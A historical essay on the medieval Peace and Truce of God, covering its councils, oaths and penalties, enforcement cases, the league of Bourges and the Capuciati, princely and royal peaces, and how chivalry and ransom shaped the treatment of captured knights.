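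One of the fullest versions comes from Thérouanne, in Flanders, where a bishop and a count issued it together. *The Peace-Pact of Drogo, bishop of Thérouanne, and Baldwin, Count of Flanders* (Ott, 2008) dates it to between 1035 and 1067. In an ordinary week, it banned fighting from Wednesday sunset to Monday sunrise. If sunrise and sunset both fall at six o'clock, that is 108 of the week's 168 hours, which left two and a half days when fighting was possible.

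The pact also closed three whole seasons. Counting only the Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays that would otherwise have been open gives the following:

| Closed season | Length in days | Open days removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of Advent to 13 January | 42 to 48 | 18 to 21 |
| Ash Wednesday to the Sunday after Easter | 54 | 22 |
| Monday before Ascension Day to the Sunday after Pentecost | 21 | 9 |

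About 105 of the year's roughly 156 Mondays, Tuesdays and Wednesdays remained open to fighting, an average of two a week. Ott starts the last season on 25 April, which in some years would remove up to twelve more days. Nearly three-quarters of the open days fell between early summer and late autumn, when armies could find fodder and the crops were in the fields or barns.

A lord who kept these rules would have found a long war very difficult, because he could not continue a siege from one week to the next, but he could still complete a cattle raid in a single Monday morning. The Truce therefore restricted wars between castle-holders more than the short raids that villagers had most reason to fear, so villagers still needed the permanent protections of the Peace. The count of Flanders kept the right to lead an armed expedition during the truce, provided that his men took only the food they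 and their horses needed.

The council of Narbonne in 1054 combined both kinds of rule. It declared that anyone who killed a Christian shed the blood of Christ, and applied its peace to all men and women in the dioceses and counties it named. Its detailed clauses were more worldly, protecting the thirty-pace circle and the farms, villages and vineyards of monks, nuns and canons, and forbidding laymen to take over church land without the owning church's consent. Goetz connects the council with a struggle between the viscounts of Narbonne and Cerdanya for control of the city, so some of those present probably had their own reasons to want a settlement.

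At Clermont in 1095, Pope Urban II renewed the truce, and the council extended the right of asylum to roadside crosses, so that a man fleeing his enemies would be as safe at a cross as inside a church. To stop criminals from exploiting this, the council ordered that anyone who committed a crime counting on such a refuge should be handed over to justice, once he had a guarantee of life and limb.

### Proof and punishment

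At Thérouanne, a man who broke the truce faced thirty years of penance and exile, and had to repair the damage before he left the diocese. If he refused, he was excommunicated, and so was anyone who knowingly helped him or spoke to him, except to urge him to do penance. The penance for theft was seven years. A thief who died before making amends could not be buried until his relatives had paid his victim, which gave them a reason to press him to pay while he was alive. On Sundays and feast days, priests blessed those who kept the truce and cursed those who broke it.

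Someone who denied the charge had to swear to his innocence and then undergo an ordeal. According to Ott, the accused carried a red-hot iron for three paces and then wore a bandage on that hand for three days. If the wound was healing well when the bandage came off, he was judged innocent, and if it was infected, he was judged guilty. The procedure at least produced a public verdict, although the verdict depended on how a burn healed and who inspected it.

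Another problem was that an excommunicated lord might find a friendlier bishop in the next diocese. Around 1041 the bishops of the provinces of Besançon and Vienne agreed to warn an offender three times, then excommunicate him and write to neighbouring bishops. No bishop was to receive him, and any who failed to support the others, whether from love or fear, could lose his rank. The rule suggests that the bishops expected some colleagues to give way. At Bourges in 1038, the archbishop had gone further and raised a militia.

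### Swearing in public

These promises depended on witnesses. According to First Things, the oath-taker swore before relics, bishops, great lords and his social inferiors, so everyone who might later accuse him had heard his promise. The oath of Verdun-sur-le-Doubs, from around 1020, opens by calling on Christians to hear the terms of the peace, but only men who bore arms swore it.

The terms could be negotiated beforehand. Ruffini-Ronzani finds evidence of long discussions at the assemblies, probably in the local language, because French expressions show through the Latin of several texts. One of these texts is the oath of Vienne, which a scribe copied into a Bible nearly half a metre tall. Ruffini-Ronzani hypothesizes that churches may have kept such books with their relics and brought them out for men to swear on. At an assembly in Douai, a churchman brandished a letter supposedly received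 from heaven.

Organisers sometimes used hostages, sureties or threats as well as solemnity. At Poitiers, early in the eleventh century, the duke of Aquitaine and other lords gave hostages and accepted the threat of excommunication. A peace sworn in Alsace towards the end of the century required anyone who had backed out but still wanted to live in the province to find seven men to stand surety for him. At Limoges in 1031, Bishop Jordan threatened to suspend church services in the city if the greater lords would not swear. Lords under that kind of pressure agreed voluntarily only in a loose sense.

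Whether anyone swore oaths at the earliest councils is uncertain. Theodor Körner argued that peace oaths began only with Verdun-sur-le-Doubs. Goetz finds this unconvincing because, if the text of the Verdun oath had been lost, no other report of that council would reveal that anyone took one. Still, he accepts that there is no firm proof of oaths in the movement's first years, though Guy's forced oath at Le Puy remains an awkward exception.

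### Who gained from the terms

Bishops wrote most of these rules and used them to protect their own interests. Goetz finds that every peace from 989 to 1038 whose terms survive protected church buildings, unarmed clergy and peasant livestock, and he treats the Church's defence of its own property as a central aim. At Saint-Paulien the bishops reserved burials to the clergy. They also barred others from forcing their way into churches but let a bishop enter to collect his dues. The Vienne oath forbade laymen to quarter troops on church land and gave them thirty days to hand back any rights over certain church property that their predecessors had not held under an earlier archbishop. These clauses did little to help villagers whose landlord was a knight.

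The bishops usually had ties to the warriors they were trying to restrain. The bishop of Limoges from 990 to 1014 was the viscount's brother, and their family also controlled the great abbey of Saint-Martial. In the regions where the Peace spread, a count or viscount ruled most bishops' cities. Le Puy and Beauvais, where the bishops did rule, produced unusually detailed rules, perhaps because a bishop who also governed had more use for them.

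But the peasants did gain something, at least on paper. The Charroux canon covers peasants and other poor people in general, though bishops who cared only about their own income could have protected just church tenants. A family that lost its plough ox might not be able to sow the next crop, so the ox was probably the most useful thing the bishops could have protected. Protecting it also served the Church, which took tithes from the harvest.

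The thirty-pace circle offers better evidence, because people changed where they built. In Catalonia, buildings crowded into these circles, which became known as *sagreres*, and Gergen reports that many villages grew out of them. People would hardly have built there if they had thought the church's protection worthless. The bishop also gained, since he alone could judge crimes committed inside the circle. Neither the circle nor the livestock rules freed a peasant from the demands of his own lord, whose rights the bishops had carefully preserved.

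### Clergy or laymen?

Mary Skinner's case for lay initiative fits many of these texts better than the older picture of a pacifist Church facing down the lords, which *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands* mocks. Goetz lists eight assemblies between 989 and 1033 that great laymen attended. Duke William V of Aquitaine led the campaign for a time, and at Charroux in 1027 or 1028 he ordered the lords of Aquitaine to keep the peace and honour the Church. Goetz adds that nobody could have carried out the peaces without support from much of the nobility. Princes later took over the Peace for their own purposes.

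The evidence best fits a joint effort for peace by bishops and great lords, often from the same families, in which the lead varied from place to place. At Le Puy, the first known move came from a bishop backed by soldiers. Bishop Jordan complained in 1031 that the secular powers wanted nothing to do with the peace, although he needed them to swear to it. The clergy also disagreed among themselves, and Bishop Gerard of Cambrai resisted the Beauvais proposal. Clerics wrote almost all the accounts, so they may have given laymen too little credit.

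### Rules and conduct

Goetz maps where the Peace applied by assuming that each council's rules covered the dioceses of the bishops who attended, but warns that the map cannot show whether anyone obeyed. The texts rarely record how many men swore or how many stayed away. Some texts are lost. The peace of Limoges in 994 is known only from a report that it happened, and the terms agreed at Narbonne around 990 come from a book of 1633.

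Copying the canons does not prove that anyone used them either. A scribe at Angoulême wrote down the Charroux canons within months of the council, hastily and with many corrections, in the back of an older manuscript. Ruffini-Ronzani thinks he did so to preserve them, not to display them. The bishops at Poitiers renewed the same canons some years later, but they may have been building on a success or responding to a failure, and the wording would be much the same in either case.

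The clergy's own record is a reason for caution. Church councils had forbidden clerics to carry weapons since at least the year 400, and Merovingian and Carolingian councils repeated the ban, but Goetz says clerics mostly ignored it. The bishops at Saint-Paulien issued it again in 994.

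## Chronicles and charters: what happened when the Peace was broken

Letters, charters and chronicles record what happened after someone broke the Peace. They cover few cases, but they show who tried to punish breaches and with how much success.

### Bishops and abbeys

By about 1100 Lambert, bishop of Arras from 1093 to 1115, was applying the Peace as ordinary law on the southern edge of Flanders. Gergen discusses three cases from Lambert's letters. In the most detailed, an official of the countess of Flanders robbed pilgrims at Bapaume, about twenty kilometres from Arras, after they had crossed every foreign land safely on their way back from Rome. Lambert told the official to return the goods or find someone to guarantee their return. He refused, so Lambert excommunicated him on the Thursday before Easter. Lambert then asked Countess Clementia to deal with her official according to the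 Peace and make him give the goods back. If he still refused, Lambert would place the official's whole castle under a ban.

In another case, the lord of Péronne complained that two men from Bapaume had broken the Peace by stealing wine from his townsmen. He wanted the bishop to get it back or do his duty. The third offender was Gonfrid, castellan of Lens, who had entered the protected ground around a church and taken people's goods. Lambert conceded that these people might have been answerable to Gonfrid's court, but held that no lay lord could act there without consulting the bishop. He gave Gonfrid fifteen days to make amends or be excommunicated, and reminded him of two biblical kings whom God had punished for arrogance.

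These letters show that people invoked the Peace in real disputes a century after the council of Charroux. They are weaker evidence that it worked, because none records that the victims recovered anything. In the pilgrims' case the excommunication had already failed, and the bishop had to turn to a countess who commanded soldiers.

Gergen, drawing on Barthélemy, reports how two cases from Béziers ended. Raimond Bliger and his sons failed the ordeal twice, and an arbitrated settlement let them give up part of their land instead of suffering the regular punishment. Pierre Riculf confessed to killing a man on a Friday in Advent, when the Truce was in force. The cathedral clergy sentenced him to seven years of exile, but pardoned him when he gave them a piece of land. Such bargains gave the Church a reason to pursue offenders. They also let a landowner buy his way out of exile with land that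 went to the Church rather than to the dead man's family.

Sometimes a spiritual penalty led to more fighting. Ott describes how Bishop Gerard of Cambrai excommunicated Walter, an earlier castellan of Lens, for refusing to observe a peace the two had sworn at Douai. In 1041 someone murdered Walter while he was praying in Gerard's cathedral. Gerard refused to bury him in the diocese, the count of Flanders protested, and Walter's widow attacked the lands of Cambrai. The two sides eventually agreed that an abbey elsewhere should take the body. Excommunication had not made Walter keep the peace, and Gerard's insistence on the penalty after Walter's death provoked the kind of attack the Peace forbade.

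The charters of Charroux abbey are harder to interpret. In 1047 the count of Auvergne returned several churches and estates, and admitted that he and his forefathers had wrongly taken a monastery from the abbey. Around 1050 Audebert of Rochemeaux, whose castle was nearby, gave back a stretch of river and a wood, and agreed that anyone who took them again should be excommunicated. In 1103 Bertrand, of the same family, made another restitution and confessed to robbery, pillage and murder. Later in the twelfth century the count of La Marche, grieving for his son, returned vineyards he had seized and conceded that the abbot should judge brawls and bloodshed in the abbot's village.

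None of these charters mentions the Peace. Gergen infers that it lay behind them, partly because the offences match the canons of 989, which let an offender escape the curse by making restitution. Several bishops who witnessed the count of Auvergne's charter had also organised Peace councils. Gergen adds that the charters cite no other law, but this is a weak argument, since the lack of citations fits older custom just as well. Monks had been threatening thieves with damnation and accepting restitution long before 989, and grief alone could explain the count of La Marche's gift.

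The Rochemeaux charters also suggest how long a settlement might last. Half a century after Audebert accepted the threat of excommunication, his family again had property to return, some of which three earlier abbots had claimed. Other lords may never have returned anything, and abbeys had less reason to record those cases.

Churchmen also made peace by mediating. Gergen cites Stephen White's study of feuds around Tours, where monks helped to arrange settlements. *The Life of Saint Arnulf, Bishop of Soissons*, by Lisiard of Crépy and Hariulf, says that Arnulf calmed feuds among the nobility in Flanders in 1083 and founded a monastery there to help keep the area peaceful. Hariulf was abbot of that monastery and collected reports of miracles at Arnulf's tomb, so he was unlikely to dwell on feuds that started again.

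### The league of Bourges

Archbishop Aimon of Bourges tried a far more forceful method in 1038. Nearly everything known about it comes from *The Peace League of Bourges*, a chapter that the monk Andrew of Fleury wrote two to five years later in his collection of Saint Benedict's miracles. Aimon and the bishops of his province required every male aged fifteen or over to swear to oppose anyone who broke the peace. Those who swore could not withdraw even if it cost them their property, and if necessary they had to take up arms against those who broke their oath.

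Aimon swore first, over relics of Saint Stephen. He promised to attack anyone who stole church property, encouraged pillage or oppressed monks, nuns and clergy, and to keep attacking until the offender gave way. He also promised that neither gifts nor ties to family and neighbours would hold him back. These were obvious temptations for Aimon, who came from the lordly house of Bourbon.

Head (1987), in *Andrew of Fleury and the Peace League of Bourges*, calls Aimon's league the only case in the early Peace movement of anyone using military force to outlaw military force. Bishop Guy had also used soldiers, at Le Puy, but to extract oaths rather than to punish men who broke them. The league gave villagers a power to retaliate that they normally lacked, because a castellan who could ignore one angry village could not ignore a whole province that had sworn to march together.

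Andrew says the plan succeeded at first. Priests carried banners out of their churches and marched with the crowd. The league demolished castles, and lords abandoned others when they heard it was coming, fleeing from peasants as if from a royal army. Only one important lord, Odo of Déols, still held out. The scale of this early success is uncertain, because Andrew names no castle that the league captured in this period and compares its members to the people of Israel. Some lords probably did submit, since Aimon could later raise a large army.

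The league then attacked Beneciacum, the castle of a lord called Stephen, whom Aimon accused of ignoring the peace. Andrew attributes the attack to greed. He says people from fourteen miles around had taken refuge there with their belongings because they feared the league's army would rob them. The league set fire to the castle and, by Andrew's count, killed more than 1,400 men, women and children, including Stephen's wife, sons and brothers. Stephen survived and went to prison in Bourges. If Andrew is even roughly right, many of the dead were the ordinary country people whom the Peace existed to protect.

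Aimon next tried to force Odo into the pact. When the armies met near the river Cher, Aimon's men saw that they were outmatched and put up to 2,000 foot soldiers on donkeys and other animals, hoping that Odo would take them for knights. The disguise failed, and the men panicked and fled along the river. Andrew writes that so many died there that their pursuers crossed on the bodies, and that 700 clergy died in one valley.

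In Andrew's account, God's judgement shaped every stage. The league won while it trusted in God and lost after it became greedy and merciless, and a ball of light fell between the armies to warn it to retreat. Andrew may have arranged events to fit this moral, and his casualty figures are probably not based on a count. But he wrote while many survivors were still alive, and he had little reason to invent a disaster for an archbishop he had at first praised. *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands* warns historians against repeating medieval praise of the Peace while overlooking the criticism Aimon received in his own time.

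The failure also has more worldly explanations. Nobody outside the league could stop Aimon from declaring a personal enemy to be an enemy of the peace. The historian John France (2010), in *Capuchins as crusaders*, says that the militia included some nobles and came into conflict with local aristocratic factions. Aimon lost the battle but kept his position, and in 1047 he was among the bishops who witnessed the count of Auvergne's restitution to Charroux.

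A similar militia formed later in the century, when the townspeople of Le Mans forced their bishop and some reluctant nobles to join them and besieged the castellan of Sillé. The Internet Medieval Sourcebook compares this campaign with the one at Bourges.

### The Capuciati

A larger popular force appeared in southern and central France in 1182. The kings of England, France and Aragon and the counts of Toulouse had been fighting over the region for decades, largely with hired soldiers. Between campaigns they dismissed these men, who stayed and lived by robbery. In 1179 a general council of the Church condemned the mercenaries and anyone who employed them. It offered people who fought them two years' remission of penance and the same Church protection as travellers to Jerusalem.

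John France pieces together what happened next from chronicles that often disagree. A carpenter from Le Puy called Durand reported a vision. In most versions, the Virgin Mary told him to have the bishop preach peace. The bishop was sceptical at first but came to support him. Those who joined swore an oath and wore a white hood with an image of the Virgin and Child, so they became known as the Capuciati, or hooded men. They paid an annual fee, had to take up arms when summoned and could not leave. One chronicler says that if a member killed another member's brother, the victim's family had to take the killer in and feed him, so the oath overrode even the duty of revenge.

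The Capuciati certainly fought. In 1183 they trapped a large band of mercenaries at Dun-le-Roi, near Bourges, apparently with help from the local lord. In one account, the lord promised to fight for the mercenaries but left them to die with their wives and families. The chronicles give death tolls of 17,000, 10,525 and about 3,000, though they may not all describe the same massacre. Their figures for money are also unreliable. One writer says the movement collected 400,000 pounds in two months from a fee of twelve pence a head. At 240 pence to the pound, that would have required eight million members.

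Within about two years the movement had collapsed. John France argues that it was drawn into the war between Richard, duke of Aquitaine and later king of England, and his rebellious barons. Unemployed mercenaries had few friends, but by the autumn of 1183 the Capuciati were siding with the rebels and so faced mercenaries paid by a powerful duke. In 1184 one of Richard's mercenary captains surprised and destroyed them. Near Auxerre, much further north, Bishop Hugh led an army against their local centre and confiscated their hoods. He ordered the peasants involved to go bareheaded in all weathers, though he later relented.

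Some chroniclers said that the Capuciati deserved this because they wanted to overturn society. According to a writer at Laon, they warned counts and princes to treat their subjects more gently. A writer at Auxerre complained that they claimed a freedom dating from Adam and Eve. John France doubts that they were revolutionaries, because the hostile accounts are mostly later than the friendly ones and the bishop's punishment was mild for a revolution. The movement's rules also banned gambling and expensive clothes, which suggests that its core members were prosperous townspeople. The argument is persuasive for Le Puy, but a movement that spread several hundred kilometres in about a year may have had different aims in different places. Peasants near Auxerre could have taken an oath against robbers and concluded that it applied to their own lords.

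The Capuciati could punish soldiers whom no great lord was protecting at the time. The rulers who hired the soldiers were most responsible for the violence, and the Capuciati lasted only months against them. The region's lords could not have policed the peace themselves, because the same wars had divided them and some had dealings with the mercenaries.

### Princes take over the Peace

According to the introduction to *Peace and Protection in the Middle Ages* (Lambert and Rollason 2009), to be in someone's "peace" means to be under his protection, and a credible threat to punish violators makes that protection effective. This takes much less effort than posting guards, because the protector has to act only after a breach. But he must then punish the offender publicly and severely, or people will stop taking his protection seriously. A duke with castles, paid knights and a court could do this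 more reliably than a bishop, and, unlike a militia of farmers, he could keep doing it for years.

Princes usually began by exempting themselves from the Truce, as the count of Flanders did. In Normandy, after defeating a rebellion in 1047, Duke William had a council proclaim a Truce that limited the barons but left him free to make war. By 1080 Norman rules required that a bishop who could not bring an offender to justice turn to the man's lord, and then to the duke's officers. The Truce thus helped to turn fighting by anyone but the prince into an offence against him.

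In Catalonia, the counts of Barcelona put the Peace and Truce into their law code, and in 1173 King Alfonso II of Aragon, who was also count of Barcelona, issued a peace in his own name. Barons resisted such laws. In 1202 Alfonso's son gained their cooperation by accepting that lords could mistreat their own peasants, the people with the least power, without answering to the king.

Across the Pyrenees, bishops and great lords kept making local agreements. Gergen cites Thomas Bisson's finding that a programme at Montpellier in 1215 had sworn members, official guardians of the peace and local armies to use against offenders. Comminges had a peace tax in 1170, which the pope confirmed. John France thinks such agreements probably had some restraining effect, but he notes that they seem to have produced no response to the mercenaries of the early 1180s. The agreements depended on lords being willing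 to act together, and these lords were at war with one another.

The German emperors took longer. Henry IV had a peace sworn for the whole Empire in 1103, but only for four years. A rule of 1186 allowed feuds to continue as long as the attacker gave three days' notice. The first imperial peace to forbid feuds permanently came in 1495, and it created a court to hear the disputes instead. The earlier peaces did have some effect. Gergen reports that in the 1120s or 1130s, under Lothar III, a knight who had broken the sworn peace lost a judicial duel, confessed, gave land to a monastery and became a monk. *The Medieval Peace Movement* summarises a 1982 article by Udo Heyn, which concludes that the German peaces succeeded to the extent that people took their conflicts to court. *Putting the violence back in the late medieval German feud* disputes some historians' view that late medieval German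 feuds were fairly restrained, citing cases that include sexual violence against women who had no part in the fighting.

### Louis VI and Thomas of Marle

Thomas of Marle, a lord in northern France, is the best-known example of a man the Church could not restrain alone. He fought his neighbours from a group of castles near Laon, seized property from an abbey of nuns and sheltered men accused of murdering the bishop of Laon. Guibert of Nogent, an abbot who lived nearby, accused him of preying on pilgrims and torturing prisoners until they paid for their release.

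In 1114 a papal legate and a council of bishops at Beauvais excommunicated Thomas. They also declared him unworthy of knighthood and, in his absence, stripped him of his sword belt. Encouraged by the bishops, King Louis VI then marched against Thomas. He took the castles of Crécy and Nogent, killed or hanged many of their defenders and returned the abbey's lands.

Even after this punishment, Thomas kept his main castle at Coucy. In 1130 he was holding merchants who had been travelling under a promise of safe conduct, and Louis marched against him again. Count Ralph of Vermandois, one of the king's allies, mortally wounded Thomas in a skirmish. Thomas was captured but refused to release the merchants even as he was dying. After Thomas's death, the king freed them and took much of the family's wealth, but Thomas's son inherited Coucy. Stopping one lord whose lands lay about 120 kilometres from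 Paris had taken sixteen years and at least two royal campaigns.

The most detailed account of these campaigns comes from Abbot Suger of Saint-Denis, a close adviser to the king who had good reason to portray Louis as the defender of churches and the poor. Thomas was also a rival whose castles the king wanted to control. *The Peace of God and Bishops at War in the Gallic Lands* notes that Guibert, who disliked Thomas, and the chronicler Orderic Vitalis criticised the bishops who supported Louis, if not the king himself. Louis may well have acted from self-interest. The merchants were freed whatever his motives, but a victim whose captor was the king's ally could not have expected the same help.

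### French kings and private war

Later French kings tried to limit private war by law. In *From God's Peace to the King's Order*, Firnhaber-Baker (2006) examines the ordinances that eight kings issued over more than a century. Historians once read them as a single royal programme, until Raymond Cazelles argued that they were unconnected responses to temporary problems. Firnhaber-Baker argues that some were short-term measures but others deliberately built on earlier ordinances. In the mid-thirteenth century, Louis IX drew heavily on the Peace and Truce of God to justify his ordinances. Philip IV and John II later relied less on religion and more on new theories of royal government.

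Louis IX's ban of 1258 did not end private war. *Violence and the State in Languedoc, 1250-1400* (Firnhaber-Baker 2017) finds nearly one hundred private wars in the judicial records of Languedoc and the Auvergne between the mid-thirteenth century and the end of the fourteenth, or roughly one every eighteen months. Firnhaber-Baker's earlier work shows that lords fought these wars mainly over land, money and power. Few lords could afford the large infantry forces and siege engines of royal armies.

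Royal officials often negotiated with the lords instead of punishing them, and frequently recognised that the lords had legitimate powers of their own. The lords often cooperated, which Firnhaber-Baker considers one reason royal authority survived the crises of the fourteenth century. Two castellans with a boundary dispute could gain from having a royal official settle it, but the settlement might do much less for villagers whose houses they had burned.

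These records cannot show whether private war became rarer. There are no comparable court records from the eleventh century, and a stronger royal court could have recorded more wars even as their number fell.

### Did lords become more violent around 1000?

Historians disagree about how violent the period was. Thomas Bisson argued in 1994 that a "feudal revolution" took place around the year 1000, in which castellans and their knights used violence to impose new dues and services on country people. Gergen places Jean-Pierre Poly and Chris Wickham on Bisson's side of the dispute, and Barthélemy and Sylvain Gouguenheim on the other.

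Much of the argument is about what the charters can prove. Monks complained more about violent lords in the eleventh century, but Barthélemy argues that this reflects a change in how they wrote. Older charters tended to follow set formulas, while newer ones described quarrels at length. Suppose an abbey recorded ten seizures of property in one generation and thirty in a later one. Seizures tripled if the abbey recorded the same share of them each time, but if it recorded one in ten at first and three in ten later, there were a hundred in both generations.

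Stephen White raises a different objection, that what a monk called plunder was often a lord's move in a dispute over property he believed he had a claim to. Both sides expected mediators to step in eventually. On this reading, a lord who took an abbey's cattle was opening a negotiation, and the monks responded with a curse.

If Bisson is right, the Peace responded to a real emergency, and any later decline in lordly violence could count partly in its favour. It was also a slow remedy, since Louis VI was still attacking castles more than 120 years after Charroux. If Barthélemy and White are right, the Peace mainly gave churches another way to press for a better settlement. The cases from Charroux and Béziers fit this view well because they ended in bargains.

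But even when a raid began as a legal claim, it harmed the people who lived there. Bertrand of Rochemeaux's charter settled his quarrel with the abbey and also acknowledged murder and bloodshed. White explains how lords and monks came to terms but says less about the villagers, who seldom took part in the negotiations. Even if violence did not increase around 1000, there may have been plenty for the Peace to reduce.

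In his piece for Arc Humanities Press, Geoffrey Koziol blames part of the disagreement on historians who specialise in the decades around 1000. He follows the Peace from its ninth-century background into the twelfth century. On this view, the Norman truce and Louis VI's campaigns belong to the history of the Peace, and a council that restrained nobody in its own generation could still have given later princes rules to enforce. But over those three centuries princes also became richer and built up courts and paid officials, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the Peace.

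Hans-Werner Goetz, quoted by Gergen, described order in this period as changing, not collapsing. That description fits the evidence better than either extreme. Churches and lords were working out who could claim what, some by bargaining and others by burning villages. The surviving charters don't show how common each method was.

### Did the crusades export the violence?

There is an old argument that the Church reduced fighting at home by sending the fighters elsewhere. The ban on killing Christians issued at Narbonne, for example, did not forbid killing non-Christians. Robert Stacey, in *Age of Chivalry*, credits the Peace and Truce with defining fairly consistent protections for non-combatants and restating the principle that Christians should fight one another differently from how they fought non-Christians.

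Carl Erdmann, Georges Duby and other historians concluded that the Peace had prepared knights for the First Crusade. Marcus Bull strongly doubts that it had much influence on knights by the late eleventh century. He thinks Urban II renewed the truce at Clermont in 1095 to reassure men who worried about what their neighbours would do to their lands while they were away. Bisson also sees the renewed peace as protection for absent crusaders' property. On that account, the crusade gave the Peace a new use but need not have been inspired by it.

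Even if the Peace did encourage men to go, France would have become safer only if the most violent ones left and then stayed away or came home changed. Guibert of Nogent reported that fighting and robbery died down as people prepared for the First Crusade, but he was writing to celebrate the crusade, and any calm was brief because most survivors returned within a few years. One of them was Thomas of Marle, who had joined Count Emicho's army, which massacred Jewish communities in the Rhineland. After he returned to France, Thomas committed the acts for which the bishops excommunicated him.

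The wars that produced the Capuciati took place more than thirty years after the Second Crusade, in a region that had sent many crusaders. By then the Church was also offering spiritual rewards for fighting mercenaries and heretics in southern France, as it had for crusading abroad. John France sees the Capuciati as a precedent for the Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209 and brought twenty years of war to Languedoc, one of the regions where the Peace had first taken hold. Some districts may have been quieter while their lords were abroad, but any estimate of whether crusading reduced violence must also include the people those lords attacked on the way to Jerusalem and after they arrived.

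## The conduct of war: whom chivalry protected

The Peace of God tried to keep armed men away from noncombatants, while chivalry dealt more with how a knight should treat a knight he had defeated. For about two centuries after 1066, few knights died fighting one another in England, and some battles on the Continent ended with hardly any deaths. Knights still took crops and burned villages on the way to those battles.

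### From killing to capture

In September 1066 King Harold of England surprised a Norwegian army at Stamford Bridge in Yorkshire. The Norwegians had arrived in about 300 ships, and the survivors needed only 24 to get home. On 20 August 1119 Henry I of England, who also ruled Normandy, fought Louis VI of France at Brémule. The Norman monk Orderic Vitalis, whose account is published online as *Orderic Vitalis, Battle of Bremule (1119)* (2013), writes that Henry had 500 knights and Louis 400, and that Henry's men captured 140. He had heard that only three knights died.

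Orderic says that few knights died at Brémule because they wore mail, feared God and felt a fellowship in arms. Strickland (2001), in *Killing or Clemency*, treats this explanation with caution. Orderic wanted to present Henry's war as just, and he left out ransom, though he describes it elsewhere as common practice. Brémule was also unusual, since much smaller fights between Normans and Frenchmen sometimes killed more men.

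Strickland's own explanation starts with money and castles. Before 1066, warriors in Britain generally killed or enslaved the enemies they defeated. In northern France, lords had largely stopped enslaving Christian captives by about 1000, and most wars were local contests between lords who needed cash to build castles and pay garrisons. A captured knight could provide it. Around that time Hugh of Lusignan complained that the duke of Aquitaine had taken captives worth 4,000 solidi from him. A captive might also surrender a fortress that would have taken months to besiege. The count of Anjou obtained Tours and two great castles this way in 1044. The enemy was also now usually a neighbour who shared his captor's religion and language, and he might be a cousin.

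Such ties affected how men fought. At Bourgthéroulde in 1124, Henry I's archers had orders to shoot only the rebels' horses, and his men captured the riders without killing any. At Lincoln in 1217, the royalist commander Fawkes de Bréauté gave his crossbowmen the same order, and the royalists held back from the pursuit to let friends and relatives escape. But at Bouvines in 1214, more than 160 knights died, which Strickland calls exceptional for the period.

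*French chivalry in twelfth-century Britain* (Gillingham, 2014) finds that very few noble knights died in battles on English soil in the two centuries after Hastings. That ended in 1265 at the Battle of Evesham, which one chronicler called murder. The royal army killed about 25 knights of aristocratic birth and mutilated the body of the rebel leader, Simon de Montfort.

Orderic's account of Brémule also shows who did not benefit from chivalry. Before the battle Henry's foragers cut the crops around Étrépagny, and the French burned a barn that belonged to monks. Orderic counts the knights who died but not the villagers, and he mentions in passing that war had emptied the whole district of people.

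### How a ransom worked

The fullest evidence about ransom comes from the Hundred Years War between England and France (1337 to 1453). *Prisoners of War in the Hundred Years War* (Ambühl, 2009) follows the ransom process from the battlefield to the final receipt.

A beaten man surrendered by giving his word to be a good and loyal prisoner. If he could not speak, he belonged to the first enemy who touched the palm of his right hand. The captor might take a helmet or gauntlet as proof. Under English rules of 1385, a soldier who moved on without getting his prisoner's word kept only half his rights to the man, and whoever found the prisoner afterwards got the other half. The prisoner was also supposed to promise to remain bound "rescued or not rescued". In the 1420s an English knight claimed that Jean du Chastel had given his word near Vendôme before his friends rescued him. Du Chastel denied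 it and won the duel that followed.

In English armies the captor owed a third of his gains to his captain, who passed a third of that share to the king. From a ransom of £9, the captor would keep £6, the captain £2 and the king £1. The captor also had to guard and feed his prisoner, and usually added the cost to the ransom. Captors held prisoners in castle towers, abbeys and private houses because there was no system of military prisons. One Frenchman said that he slept on the floor between two beds, with three English guards in each.

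Writers on chivalry advised against ransoms that would ruin a man's family. In practice, captors guessed what a prisoner could pay from his rank, office, reputation and richer relatives. One of the most common ransoms in the English garrisons of Normandy between 1420 and 1440 was 20 gold crowns plus a silver mark towards costs, or about £5.50. The captor kept about £3.67 after his captain took a third. An archer on sixpence a day would have needed nearly five months to earn as much. A captor who killed the man instead got only his equipment.

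Few soldiers carried that kind of money, so captors often released a prisoner on parole, that is, on his promise to return. He received a safe-conduct through enemy territory, and someone of means stood as guarantor. In 1444 the duke of Somerset guaranteed the English knight John Handford, promising that if Handford had not raised about £910 within four months, he would either pay it himself or return Handford, dead or alive. Once paid, the captor issued a receipt.

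Disputes over prisoners went to a captain, a military court or, in France, the Parlement of Paris, the highest royal court. Most were about who owned a prisoner or how much he owed. When a prisoner had been killed, the judges usually had to decide how much money the captor had lost. Ambühl found only one case that treated such a killing as a crime against the prisoner, the trial of Joan of Arc, whose judges were looking for charges to bring against her. In an interview quoted in Tea at Trianon's *Medieval Prisoners of War* (2020), Ambühl says the rules of ransom existed to protect the captor's economic interests, not the captive's wellbeing.

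### When captors killed

A prisoner who could not pay was in danger. Ambühl quotes a monk of Saint-Denis who reported that, during the English invasion of Normandy, captors hanged or drowned every man who said he had no ransom. A prisoner with rich connections might face torture instead. The French knight Henri Gentian told the Parlement in 1440 that his captor had knocked out some of his teeth, pierced his nose and put him naked into a pit of snakes. The captor wanted the duke of Bourbon to pay for Gentian's release, and the duke had not answered his letters. Bystanders objected, but nobody stopped the captor.

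Competition for ransoms could also get prisoners killed. After the French stormed Jargeau in 1429, they set out for Orléans with a large group of English prisoners, but killed most of them on the road in a quarrel over who owned them.

The French knights who fought at Courtrai in Flanders on 11 July 1302 were worth ransoming. Their opponents were mostly townsmen on foot, whose commanders had forbidden them to stop for prisoners or plunder before they had won. The Flemings gave no quarter. About a thousand French knights and nobles died, including the commander, Count Robert of Artois, and the victors hung hundreds of golden spurs in a local church. An army that stops to collect captives can lose the battle, and Strickland notes that the English, too, decided before Crécy in 1346 to take no prisoners. The Flemings also had little reason to expect mercy if they lost, because less than two months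 earlier rebels in Bruges had killed French soldiers in their lodgings at dawn. Ambühl finds that fights between nobles and commoners often ended in bloodshed like that at Courtrai.

At Agincourt on 25 October 1415, the English had taken many prisoners when the French rearguard seemed ready to attack. Henry V ordered his men to kill the captives. The chronicler Jean de Wavrin, who was with the French army, says that the captors refused because they did not want to lose their ransoms, so the king ordered an esquire and 200 archers to do it. Nobody knows how many prisoners died. Some of the greatest lords and some humbler men survived. Ambühl's figures from royal accounts suggest that ransoms of £10, £15 and £20 were the most common for the lower ranks.

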